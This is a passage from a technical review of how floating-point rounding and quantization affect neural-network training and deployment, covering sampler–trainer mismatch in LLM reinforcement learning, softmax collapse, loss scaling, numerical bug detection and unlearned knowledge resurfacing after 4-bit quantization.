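Qi and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to BF16. They run both programs in FP16, which is more precise, and use loss scaling to keep small gradients from underflowing. Loss scaling multiplies the loss by a large constant and later divides the gradients by the same constant. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning can do without BF16's wider range because earlier training has already settled the size of the model's weights and intermediate values.

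A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored similarly on two maths competitions in BF16, FP16 and FP32. But the mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities for whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

For the training test, Qi and colleagues chose 1,460 maths problems that the model solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time, so a model trained with a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. In BF16, GRPO reached 73 percent in one software framework and 84 percent in another before its accuracy collapsed. Token-level truncation delayed the collapse, and masking whole answers prevented it. The masked run reached 95 percent on these problems and 34 percent on the AIME 2024 problems. FP16 runs reached 99 percent and 39 percent on the same two sets, even with plain importance sampling. Qi and colleagues present the difference between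 the masked BF16 run and the FP16 runs as evidence of the deployment gap, but masking also makes the gradient noisier and slows learning, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the gap.

In another test, they kept the trainer in BF16 and ran the sampler in FP32. Training became stable, but sampling took nearly three times as long. The benefits of FP16 also appeared in a mixture-of-experts model, a 14-billion-parameter model and a model that uses LoRA adapters.

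Yu and colleagues later found almost no benefit from FP16 on their three mixture-of-experts models. The averages were 31.0, 36.1 and 68.5 percent with FP16, and 31.0, 35.8 and 68.3 percent without any correction. However, their uncorrected runs did not collapse, so the comparison could not show whether FP16 prevents collapse. Reducing the mismatch seems to help when the mismatch limits training, which may never happen in short or easy runs.

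### A sampler that matches the trainer exactly

Switching from BF16 to FP16 changes the arithmetic of the whole model as well as the mismatch between sampler and trainer. To isolate the mismatch, Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, a sampler that uses the trainer's own model code and batch-invariant kernels. Its token probabilities are bitwise identical to the trainer's. They compared it with ordinary sampling in vLLM, training with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no clipping that could hide the effect.

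On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the run with vLLM improved at first but began to decline after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training stayed stable, and the training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME 2024 reward 0.534. A 1.7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

They then tested GRPO on the smaller model. To limit each update, GRPO needs the token's probability before the update, which the trainer can recompute or the sampler can record. With vLLM as the sampler, the training reward fell in both cases. When the trainer recomputed the probabilities, the reward dropped from about 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps and eventually to almost zero. When the trainer used the sampler's recorded probabilities, the reward declined to about 0.4. The VeXact run stayed near 0.93. The comparison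 led to the same conclusion with two other random seeds, a Llama model and a different set of problems.

Standard monitoring gave little warning. When the trainer recomputed the probabilities, the usual estimates of how far the model had moved stayed close to VeXact's for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

To find out why using the sampler's record also failed, Zhong and colleagues checked the direction of the updates during the first ten steps of training on school maths. An update should make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. With vLLM, 17.3 percent of token log-probabilities moved in the wrong direction, while with VeXact none did. They suggest that the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, exploits numerical artefacts in the trainer. An update may improve the trainer's numbers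 through a quirk of its rounding that the sampler does not share, and so bring no benefit when the sampler uses the new weights.

Chance is a simpler explanation that could also account for the count of wrong directions. One step changes most probabilities only slightly. If an update should raise a log-probability by 0.005 but rounding makes the two programs' values differ by 0.01, the measured direction can be wrong. Part of the update would then be lost in noise without any systematic exploitation. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how large the wrong movements were and whether they repeated from step to step.

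VeXact also provides a reference for judging corrections. The correction that came closest to it truncated the ratio for each token and rejected whole answers whose accumulated mismatch was too large. Its reward curve closely followed VeXact's, so in that experiment, at least, the deployment gap was small once the gradient had been corrected. Zhong and colleagues note that without such a reference, developers have to choose the thresholds largely by trial and error.

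### Where the two programs round

Stable training may not need the sampler and the trainer to agree exactly. Ke and colleagues looked for places where the two round at different steps of the same calculation. For example, a compiler can fuse two operations into one kernel, which keeps the intermediate result in FP32 and rounds only at the end, while separate kernels also round the intermediate result to BF16.

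For example, the exact product of 1.23 and 1.11 is 1.3653. On a machine with three decimal digits, a program that rounds this to 1.37 and then multiplies by 3 gets 4.11. A program that keeps all the digits until the end gets 4.0959, which it rounds to 4.10.

The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with compilation turned on or off separately in the sampler and the trainer. Training was stable when both or neither used compilation, and it collapsed when only one did. In one comparison, turning compilation off in the sampler made its arithmetic coarser but restored stability, because the trainer's arithmetic was equally coarse. This suggests that low precision alone does not cause the collapse.

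They found three regions of Qwen models in which fusion changes where rounding happens. One is the rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which encodes a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. The others are part of the activation function and the normalization after each residual addition. They changed only the trainer, so that it kept the intermediate results of these regions in FP32, as the sampler did. The ordinary BF16 runs collapsed for all four models they tried, but the changed runs did not. Changing the RoPE region alone was enough to prevent the collapse, and it slowed the training computation by at most about 2 percent.

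This change reduced the measured mismatch, the average of log q − log p over the sampled tokens, by only 22 percent for one model, 9 percent for another and 3 percent for Qwen3-1.7B. Raising the precision of the activation function alone increased the mismatch for two of the three models measured. The average mismatch is therefore a poor guide to whether training will collapse.

Marek and Ryabinin's explanation suggests that the direction of the errors matters more. Ke and colleagues examined where the values in the three regions lay between neighbouring BF16 numbers. Evenly spread values would round up and down equally often, but these were markedly uneven, so their errors could be biased in one direction. The team calls this analysis exploratory and did not show that the unevenness causes the collapse.

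### Learning rate and response length

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that the mismatch is partly an effect of the training itself. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the mismatch began to rise at about step 300, when accuracy collapsed. The gradient should shrink as a model learns its training problems, but it grew, which suggests that noise increasingly dominated it. Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small. They suspect that training had moved the weights into a region where rounding errors have larger effects, but leave this open.

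A low learning rate from the start would waste the early steps, when training is safe and fast, so their method bases the schedule on when answers suddenly become longer. At about step 100, the average answer grew from 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the error in the gradient is at most a constant times the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length makes this bound nine times larger. The schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals, each about 1.8 times the step at which answers suddenly become longer, until the rate reaches a tenth of its initial value. This stabilized training for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

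Zhang and colleagues also say that FP16 was not enough to prevent collapse. In their test of importance sampling, token-level truncation was the only variant that prevented it. But Qi and colleagues had found that token-level truncation failed and whole-answer masking succeeded. The studies used different models, problems and settings, so a correction that worked in one may fail elsewhere.

### Updates too small for BF16

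Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, describe a mismatch that none of these measurements include. The trainer normally keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and gives the sampler a copy rounded to BF16. Near 0.01, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight there has to change by about 0.00003 before the rounded copy changes. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a typical step changes the weight by about 0.000001, so it takes about 30 steps in the same direction to change the rounded copy.

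On Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of the sampler's weights changed at each step, and the sampler was 50 to 150 steps behind the trainer's master copy. In a test with 64 logic puzzles, one training step raised the accuracy of an FP32 sampler from 17 to 84 percent, while a BF16 sampler was still at 19 percent after three steps.

Importance sampling does not correct this delay. The trainer usually computes its probabilities in BF16 too, so it rounds away the same updates. The ratio between the two programs' probabilities therefore stays close to 1. Gao and Gao measured an average difference of about 0.01 per token between trainer and sampler throughout a run, while the difference between the master copy and the sampler grew to between 0.10 and 0.45. Their result also complicates the advice to lower the learning rate, because smaller updates take longer to cross a BF16 boundary.

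Their remedy uses stochastic rounding to make the sampler's copy of the weights, so that a small change to a weight slightly raises the chance that it rounds to the next BF16 number. The trainer must also compute its gradient from this copy, since stochastic rounding alone made training collapse. In 25 matched comparisons on models with up to 4 billion parameters, the method scored more than one point higher in 18 and more than one point lower in one, with an average gain of 6.1 points. Several settings had only one run, and most of the gain came from logic puzzles with long answers. In the one case where it lost, the model quickly learned to give answers without any working. Ordinary rounding did better there because it slowed this change, and averaging the weights over recent steps restored the delay.

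The delay also affects which copy of the model a developer should keep. In one programming run with ordinary rounding, the sampler's BF16 copy scored 59.8 percent and the more precise FP32 master scored 9.1 percent. Training had rewarded only the BF16 copy's outputs, so the master contained many small changes that had never been tested. An FP16 version made from a saved master scored 16.5 percent, while a BF16 version of the same master scored 58.5 percent.

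### Numerical discrepancy and policy lag

Large systems add a more visible delay. To keep all the chips busy, the sampler and trainer often run at the same time, and the sampler may write long answers with weights that are many steps old. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this effect from rounding by computing a third probability, p_old, with the trainer's arithmetic and the sampler's older weights. The per-token difference then splits exactly:

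δₜ = [log p(yₜ) − log p_old(yₜ)] + [log p_old(yₜ) − log q(yₜ)].

The first bracket is the policy lag, caused by the change in the weights, and the second is the numerical discrepancy, caused by the difference in arithmetic.

They trained small Qwen models on Countdown for 40 steps under several conditions, with three runs of each. With an FP8 sampler, the numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 per token throughout. With a BF16 sampler that kept its initial weights, the lag between sampler and trainer grew by two orders of magnitude. Each update moves the trainer further from the sampler and makes the next gradient less accurate, which can push the trainer further away.

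The table gives their results for Qwen3-0.6B. Deviation measures how far the final model's probabilities are from those of a model trained with an up-to-date BF16 sampler. A value of 1 is the typical distance between two such models trained independently. Accuracy is the percentage of test problems answered correctly.

| Correction | FP8 sampler: deviation | FP8 sampler: accuracy | Old weights: deviation | Old weights: accuracy | FP8 and old weights: deviation | FP8 and old weights: accuracy |
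|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4 | 345 | 0.2 | 107 | 0.2 |
| PPO clipping | 14.3 | 26.2 | 699 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0.74 | 43.2 | 4.5 | 20.9 | 3.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 28.1 | 18.4 |
| Importance sampling with centering | 1.1 | 46.0 | 2.1 | 32.0 | 2.6 | 30.5 |
| Discrepancy-lag correction | – | – | 1.9 | 31.7 | 2.2 | 30.3 |

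The untrained model scored 8.2 percent, and training with the up-to-date BF16 sampler raised the score to 46.5 percent. Score centering matched that result with the FP8 sampler, so removing the drift was enough in that case. When the sampler used old weights, score centering did much worse, and the methods that also reweight tokens did best.

Li and colleagues' discrepancy-lag correction centers the numerical discrepancy, clips the ratio p/p_old, and updates the sampler's weights when the effective sample size falls below half the batch. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted tokens would carry as much information as the unequally weighted ones. On Qwen3-1.7B, the method reached 51.9 percent accuracy, compared with 57.6 percent for training with an up-to-date sampler and 0.5 percent for importance sampling alone. Much of its advantage came from updating the sampler.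 Without that step, two of the three runs ended below the untrained model's accuracy.

PPO, from which GRPO takes its clipping, failed with old weights in these tests but not in Marek and Ryabinin's. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the denominator of the clipped ratio is computed. Clipping limits the lag if the denominator comes from the sampler's weights, but not if the trainer computes it just before each batch, because the ratio then leaves out the lag.

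The roughly constant discrepancy that Li and colleagues measured seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who saw the mismatch rise before a collapse. Zhang's measure adds the differences over a whole answer, so longer answers raise it even if the error per token stays the same. Length explains only part of the rise, because answers became longer around step 100 and the mismatch rose around step 300. Li and colleagues measured only 40 steps, on answers of at most 377 tokens, so their results show that the discrepancy stays steady in healthy early training, but not whether it does in a model close to collapse.

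### Sampling in FP8 and below

Reinforcement learning needs many sampled answers, so developers often run the sampler in a coarser, faster format than the trainer. Marek and Ryabinin tested how coarse the sampler's format can be on Qwen3-30B-A3B with a BF16 trainer. With an FP8 sampler, uncorrected training was stable and reached 58 percent accuracy on the training problems. When they also stored the key-value cache in a 4-bit floating-point format, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52 percent and truncated importance sampling 51. With 8-bit integers in the sampler and a 4-bit integer cache, score centering reached 30 percent, truncated importance sampling 12, and every other method less than 5. The corrections prevented collapse but did not recover all the lost accuracy. Some of the loss probably occurs because the coarser sampler writes worse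 answers.

Earlier reports differ on how dangerous the mismatch is. Marek and Ryabinin cite one group that trained stably with FP8 sampling and only token-level importance sampling, and a Microsoft team whose runs diverged in BF16 despite efforts to minimize the mismatch. Marek and Ryabinin think both results are consistent with a drift that builds up slowly, so that a mild mismatch causes trouble only in long runs. Their experiments do not test this directly, because they deliberately made the mismatch severe so that failures would appear within a few hundred steps.

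The trainer can also round the way the sampler does. Marek and Ryabinin recommend using the same quantization in both programs where possible, and Ke and colleagues describe systems that run the trainer's forward pass with the sampler's low-precision matrix products or match the order of FP8 conversions. This makes the trainer's arithmetic coarser but keeps the two sets of probabilities close together. QeRL samples with a quantized model and uses the extra noise to encourage more varied answers.

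## Networks shaped by overflow, underflow and lost digits

Training can go wrong even when a single program does all the arithmetic. The training equations assume exact gradients, so if a gradient rounds to zero or a logarithm receives a zero, the network may stop learning or learn something the equations do not predict.

### When a confident answer has zero loss

Classifiers and language models are usually trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss −log p, where p is the probability softmax assigns to the correct answer. The gradient for the correct answer's logit is p − 1, so training raises that logit. The gradient for a wrong answer's logit is that answer's probability, so training lowers that logit. In exact arithmetic, these gradients sum to zero.

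Suppose there are two classes and the correct logit leads by m. After the usual subtraction of the largest logit, programs compute

p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)).

In FP32 the next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, and adding anything smaller than half that gap leaves 1 unchanged. Adding exp(−m) to 1 therefore has no effect once m, the correct logit's lead, exceeds 24 × ln 2, or about 16.6. The computed probability p of the correct class is then exactly 1, so the loss and the correct logit's gradient are both 0. The wrong logit's gradient stays nonzero, because the program never adds it to 1 and FP32 can store very small numbers. When m is 20, the exact gradients are about −2 × 10⁻⁹ for the correct logit and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the wrong one, but the program returns 0 and 2 × 10⁻⁹.

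Maaz (2026) gives the general rule in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. A format with b significant bits, counting the implicit leading 1, reaches this point at m = b × ln 2, which is about 5.5 in BF16, 7.6 in FP16 and 36.7 in FP64 (64-bit). Training with a loss computed in BF16 therefore stops raising the correct logit once the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 99.6 percent. With more than two classes, m is the correct logit's lead over all the wrong answers combined.

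### Grokking and softmax collapse

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this effect softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* and used it to explain a puzzle about grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Researchers mostly study grokking on small arithmetic tasks, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. On small training sets, networks usually needed weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, to grok, and nobody was sure why.

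Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on this task without weight decay and counted the examples that had collapsed. Accuracy on new pairs of numbers stopped improving when collapse began, which happened earlier in FP32 than in FP64 and earlier still in FP16. When the network trained on only 40 percent of the possible pairs, collapse began before accuracy on new pairs had improved at all. In another test, they took a run that would have generalized and removed the correct logits' gradients from epoch 6,000 onwards, and learning stopped in much the same way.

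The leads grow this large because, once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by the same factor above 1 lowers the loss. Logits of 2 and 0 give a loss of 0.127, while 4 and 0 give 0.018 for the same prediction. Prieto and colleagues call lowering the loss this way naive loss minimization, and in many networks it amounts to scaling up the weights.

They tested two remedies. StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

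s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

With StableMax, logits of 20 and 0 give 21 and 1, which are close enough to add accurately. Networks using it grokked on three standard tasks without weight decay. A second remedy, an optimizer called ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights, so training cannot simply scale them up. Networks trained with ⊥Grad generalized without first having a long phase of memorization.

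Neither remedy is a general improvement. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, accuracy fell from 69.3 percent to 65.9 with StableMax and 69.0 with ⊥Grad. A small GPT-2 language model had the correct next token among its top five guesses 60.5 percent of the time with ordinary training and 51.9 percent with StableMax. The methods are more useful as evidence about what causes delayed generalization than as training methods.

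### Loss spikes after memorization

Networks that keep training after memorizing their examples sometimes show sudden jumps in the loss, called slingshots. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trace these jumps to the gradients that survive softmax collapse. After collapse, each step lowers the wrong logits slightly, but nothing raises the correct one. The average of the last layer's weight vectors, which would stay fixed in exact arithmetic, drifts and pushes the outputs of the layer below in the opposite direction. The two effects reinforce each other and grow exponentially. Eventually the correct logit's lead falls below the collapse threshold on a few examples, and its gradient suddenly returns.

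The jump in the loss then comes from Adam, a common optimizer that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. After a long period of gradients around 3 × 10⁻⁹, a returning gradient of about 10⁻⁷ makes the updates about 40 times larger. In the experiments, this drove the networks' predictions back to nearly random guessing.

Computing only the loss in FP64 removed the spikes, as did subtracting the mean from the logit gradients so that they summed to zero again. These results support rounding as the cause, although earlier work had mostly attributed the spikes to the optimizer's dynamics. The spikes were not always harmful. On a modular division task, each one coincided with a jump in test accuracy, which eventually reached 100 percent.

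Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, remove the error at its source by rewriting the gradient for the correct logit:

1/(1 + exp(−m)) − 1 = −exp(−m)/(1 + exp(−m)).

The two sides are mathematically equal, but on the right the small number also appears in the numerator, so it survives even if the denominator rounds to 1. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, test accuracy reached 94.3 percent in FP32 and 93.3 percent in BF16 with the standard loss, and 100 percent in both formats with the corrected loss. On a harder task without weight decay, accuracy with the standard loss had reached 61 percent when a spike cut it to 23 percent. With the corrected loss, it reached 85 percent.

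Barron and colleagues also explain why default settings lead to this problem. Adam adds a small constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, to the number it divides by. With weight decay, the lead should stop growing at about ln(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the default. The FP32 threshold of 16.6 is slightly lower, so a network reaches it shortly before the lead would have settled. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the lead settles at about 16.1 and the standard loss causes no spikes.

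The evidence from language models is less clear. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 110 million parameters in BF16 but computed the loss in FP32, as is standard. At each step, about 4,000 of 130,000 tokens had a loss of exactly zero, mostly in predictable text such as the "org" in "example.org". But the logits grew more when the loss was computed in FP64, averaging 498 after 100,000 steps compared with 183 in FP32. They suspect that uneven word frequencies drive this growth and that low precision partly held it back. Barron and colleagues say that the extreme leads in their own experiments are uncommon in large-scale training.

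They also fixed an error in distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's probabilities. The gradient is the difference between the two models' probabilities, so cancellation makes it inaccurate when they nearly agree. If the student starts as an exact copy, the gradient should be zero, but standard programs compute the two sets of probabilities by slightly different steps. In BF16 this leaves a gradient of about 10⁻³, which Adam amplifies until the student drifts from the teacher and loses accuracy.

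### A biased sum in attention

Rounding errors can also derail training when they are always in the same direction. For more than two years, developers reported that GPT-2 training in BF16 with flash attention, a memory-saving attention kernel, would run normally for thousands of steps before the loss exploded. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, recomputed parts of the model in FP32 until they found the one operation responsible, the weighted sum of the value vectors in the second layer.

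Before normalization, the token with the highest attention score has a weight of exp(0) = 1. If two tokens tie for the highest score, the sum contains two unaltered BF16 numbers. When these have the same exponent, their sum has at most one bit too many for BF16, so it either fits exactly or lies halfway between two neighbours. Halfway cases normally round up about as often as down. But the kernel adds in FP32, and many tiny terms of the same sign push the total just past the midpoint, so it always rounds away from zero. For example, −4.70399 is just past the midpoint between −4.6875 and −4.71875, so it rounds to −4.71875.

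The affected values were mostly negative, so the errors were too. These errors entered the gradient in a similar direction at every step and built up in the model's weights. Qiu and Yao's remedy subtracts a different constant from the scores when there is a tie, so that no softmax weight equals exactly 1. This does not change softmax in exact arithmetic. With the change, a small GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps in BF16 without the explosion. Qiu and Yao studied only this failure in GPT-2 and leave open whether the same mechanism affects other designs or FP8.

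### A linear network that computes with underflow

Lost digits usually harm training, but OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network that depends on them. The network has three linear layers with no activation functions between them. In exact arithmetic, these layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer, because multiplying by several matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by their product.

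The smallest positive normal number in FP32, t = 2⁻¹²⁶, is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. TensorFlow, the software OpenAI used, turned off subnormal numbers for most operations, so any result closer to zero than t became zero. Two values of 0.6t each become zero, but their sum, 1.2t, does not. A linear function must give the same result whether it adds two inputs first or processes them separately and adds the outputs. Flushing small values to zero breaks this rule, so it can act as an activation function.

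To use this effect, OpenAI divided the first layer's outputs by 2¹²⁵, which brought them close to t, and multiplied the final outputs by the same factor. With ordinary training, the network recognized handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 94 percent accuracy on the training images and 92 percent on the test images. With evolution strategies, a different training method, it reached more than 99 percent on the training images and 96.7 percent on the test images.

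Ordinary training uses backpropagation, which computes gradients by applying a calculus rule to each operation. The rule for a linear layer is the same whether or not the hardware has flushed the result to zero, so the gradients are those of an exactly linear network and give no information about how to use the flushing. Evolution strategies make random changes to the weights, run the network with each change, and move the weights towards the changes that worked best. They need only the network's outputs, which include the effects of underflow.

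The network had to be deliberately scaled to reach this range because ordinary activations are far larger. Its weights are also suited to software that flushes subnormals to zero. On software that keeps them, the layers would be almost exactly linear again, and the extra accuracy would probably disappear. Some reinforcement learning researchers suspect that optimizers exploit rounding during training, but that effect is much harder to isolate.

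### Loss scaling

The stable FP16 runs in reinforcement learning relied on loss scaling because gradients are often smaller than 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸), the smallest positive number FP16 can represent. Multiplying the loss by a constant S before backpropagation makes every gradient S times larger. The program then converts the gradients to FP32, divides them by S and updates the master weights.

A gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes zero in FP16. Multiplying it by a loss scale of S = 65,536 gives about 0.00066, which FP16 can store with three correct digits. The scale can also be too large. With the same S, a gradient of 1 becomes 65,536, which exceeds FP16's maximum of 65,504 and overflows to infinity.

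*Mixed Precision Training* (2017) reports that an object-detection network failed to train in FP16 without loss scaling, but matched its FP32 accuracy when the loss was multiplied by 8. Gradients between 2⁻²⁷ and 2⁻²⁴ therefore mattered for this network, while smaller ones did not. Other networks need a much larger scale factor S. In a worked example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every gradient in the first layer was zero without scaling, and 35.9 percent were still zero with S = 65,536. The last one became nonzero only at S = 2²⁸, where any gradient above about 0.00024 would overflow.

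Most programs therefore adjust the loss scale during training. As Qi and colleagues describe, they raise it after a number of steps without overflow and lower it as soon as a gradient becomes infinite. BF16's wider range makes loss scaling unnecessary, but its lower precision makes softmax collapse and biased sums more likely.

### Finding numerical defects in programs

Many numerical failures come from a formula that is mathematically correct but fails for some inputs when computed in finite precision. A common example is computing softmax and then taking the logarithm in a separate step. Suppose the logits are 100.9 and −100.9, and the first class is correct. The second class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁸, which FP32 rounds to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The loss multiplies this by the second class's label, which is 0, and the result is NaN, which ruins the training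 run even though the model's prediction was confident and correct. Computing the logarithm of softmax directly from the logits avoids this, as does keeping the logarithm's input above a small positive number.

Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection*, studied 397 numerical bugs that developers had reported on GitHub. Most of them (239) involved unsupported data types or operations. Another 97 involved precision, and only about a third of those came from rounding. In 179 cases, the program simply gave a wrong result. CPUs can record an overflow or an invalid operation in a status flag, but GPUs cannot, so developers have to add their own checks. The team's tool, GPU-NBDetect, reported 226 bugs in four libraries, and developers confirmed 60.

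Some tools look for defects without running the program. RANUM, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects*, uses interval arithmetic to compute the range of possible inputs to each operation. In the example above, the softmax output can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so RANUM flags the logarithm. These ranges may include values that never occur, so RANUM then searches for weights and an input that cause the failure, and for a training example that would produce those weights. On a benchmark of 63 networks with 79 known defects, it found all three in about 93 percent of attempts.

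A wrong finite number is harder to notice than a NaN. PyTorch's cosine similarity function, which compares the directions of two vectors, treats any vector length below 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁸. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) reports an input for which the function returned 0.84 instead of 0.91, so the program that used the result computed a cost of 0.160 instead of 0.090.

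Their tool trains a small classifier for each of 61 unstable functions. Each classifier predicts whether larger or smaller inputs would make its function fail, and the tool uses these predictions to search for a failing input to the whole program. It found all 79 defects in the benchmark that RANUM used and 13 in 15 real applications, although developers had confirmed only one of the 13. One failure made a brain-scan model answer "no tumor" when the right answer was "tumor". The tool deliberately searches for inputs that cause failures, so this example does not show how often such an error would happen in a clinic.

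Deep-learning frameworks also contain bugs. *Grounding Deep Learning Framework Testing in Data Flow* (2026) describes FlowMuT, a testing tool that detected 79 of them, compared with 28 for the best earlier tool. Of its 55 new bug reports, 18 concerned silent changes to values or gradients.

Developers can also monitor rounding during a training run. Chen (2026), in *Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators*, describes noisefloat, which by default carries three versions of each value and rounds each one up or down at random. The spread between the versions is used to estimate how many digits are reliable after each operation. The tool cannot track individual additions inside a vendor's matrix kernel, so it perturbs the kernel's inputs instead. Chen tested it on operations with deliberately added instabilities, so it is less certain how well it detects unknown defects.

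Maaz used property-based testing, in which a programmer states a rule that must always hold and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. One rule was that the gradients of each softmax output must add up to zero. In PyTorch, the logits 0 and 37 broke this rule in FP64, where collapse begins at a logit gap of 36.7. Another rule was that a student identical to its teacher must have a zero gradient, which the logits 0 and 1 broke.

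The same test found a bug in the code that Barron and colleagues published as a fix. Logits of 10³⁰⁸ and −10³⁰⁸ gave NaN gradients, while PyTorch's own softmax correctly gave zeros. Logits that large are unrealistic, but the same failure occurs for the first token in a text when attention hides later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity. Barron and colleagues corrected the code and said their experiments had used a version without the bug, which a coding agent had apparently introduced while simplifying the code for publication.

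## Quantization and deployment: when the served model differs from the tested one

Developers often test a language model in BF16 and then serve a copy with 8-bit or 4-bit weights. Quantization stores a trained model's numbers in a coarser format to save memory and time. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), a review of quantized serving, reports that 4-bit weights shrink a 14-billion-parameter model from about 28 GB to about 10 GB. Unlike the rounding inside a kernel, quantization rounds the weights once, before the model receives any prompts. Every user therefore gets the same altered weights, and batch-invariant kernels do not remove this error.

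### How a weight becomes one of sixteen numbers

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, handles a small group of weights at a time, often 32 to 128 of them.

1. Choose a step size Δ. One common rule for N bits divides the largest absolute value in the group by 2ᴺ⁻¹.
2. Divide each weight by Δ.
3. Round the result to the nearest whole number that the format can hold, and store it.
4. When the model runs, multiply the stored number by Δ.

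Four bits can hold the whole numbers from −8 to 7. If the weight furthest from zero is −0.8, then Δ is 0.8/8 = 0.1, and the stored weights can take sixteen values from −0.8 to 0.7. A weight of 0.31 becomes 3.1 after dividing by Δ, 3 after rounding, and 0.3 after multiplying by Δ. For values in range, the error is at most half a step, or 0.05. A weight of 0.79 is out of range, so it becomes 0.7, an error of 0.09.

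Because the steps are evenly spaced, this limit is absolute, while the unit roundoff of a floating-point format limits the relative error. A weight of 0.04 becomes zero, a relative error of 100 percent. In a dot product with inputs x₁ to xₙ, the rounded weights change the result by at most

(Δ/2) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

Rounding a weight to the nearest quantization step changes it by at most half a step. In a dot product with 4,096 inputs of magnitude 1 and a step of 0.1, rounding the weights can therefore change the output by up to about 205. If the rounding errors are independent and uniformly distributed with mean zero, the standard deviation of the change is only about 1.8.

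Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to reduce the damage from rounding. GPTQ adjusts weights to compensate for rounding errors, and AWQ rescales the most important weights before rounding them. Some formats also round the intermediate values that the model computes. This is harder because a few of these values can be 100 times larger than the average, so their whole group has to be rounded with a large step.

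Suppose fine-tuning changes the weight from 0.31 to 0.34. Dividing 0.34 by 0.1 gives 3.4, which rounds to 3, so the 4-bit copy holds 0.3 both before and after the edit. With 8 bits, the step is 0.8/128 = 0.00625 and the two weights become 0.3125 and 0.3375, which preserves 0.025 of the 0.03 change.

Editing a weight changes its 4-bit copy only if the edit moves the weight past a rounding midpoint, such as 0.35 when stored values are 0.1 apart. An edit of 0.03 does so for about 30 percent of starting points, and an edit of 0.0003 for about 0.3 percent. When an edit crosses a midpoint, the stored weight jumps by a full step. Changing 0.34 to 0.36, for example, moves the stored value from 0.3 to 0.4, five times the intended change. Fine-tuning makes many tiny edits, so quantization erases most of them and magnifies a few. BF16 rounding delayed reinforcement-learning updates in the same way,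 but those updates could add up until they crossed a boundary, whereas a finished model gets no further updates.

### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

Fine-tuning is also a common way to make a model forget something, such as a copyrighted book or a person's private details, when retraining without that text would cost too much. Unlearning methods usually combine an objective that makes the model worse at reproducing the text with one that preserves its other abilities. Their learning rates are typically 10⁻⁵ or lower, compared with a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in the pretraining of Llama 3 8B, so the weights change very little.

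*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how quantization affects such models. One test used a model that had memorized the Harry Potter novels. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the novels' text less probable, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as an example of a bad answer. The table shows how closely the model's continuations of passages matched the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

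| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on text to keep | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, plus a penalty for changed probabilities on text to keep | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, plus training on text to keep | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, plus a penalty for changed probabilities on text to keep | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
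| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

At full precision, models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, across the unlearning methods that protect other abilities, and 4-bit quantization raised this to 83 percent. On a set of news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave much the same result as round-to-nearest.

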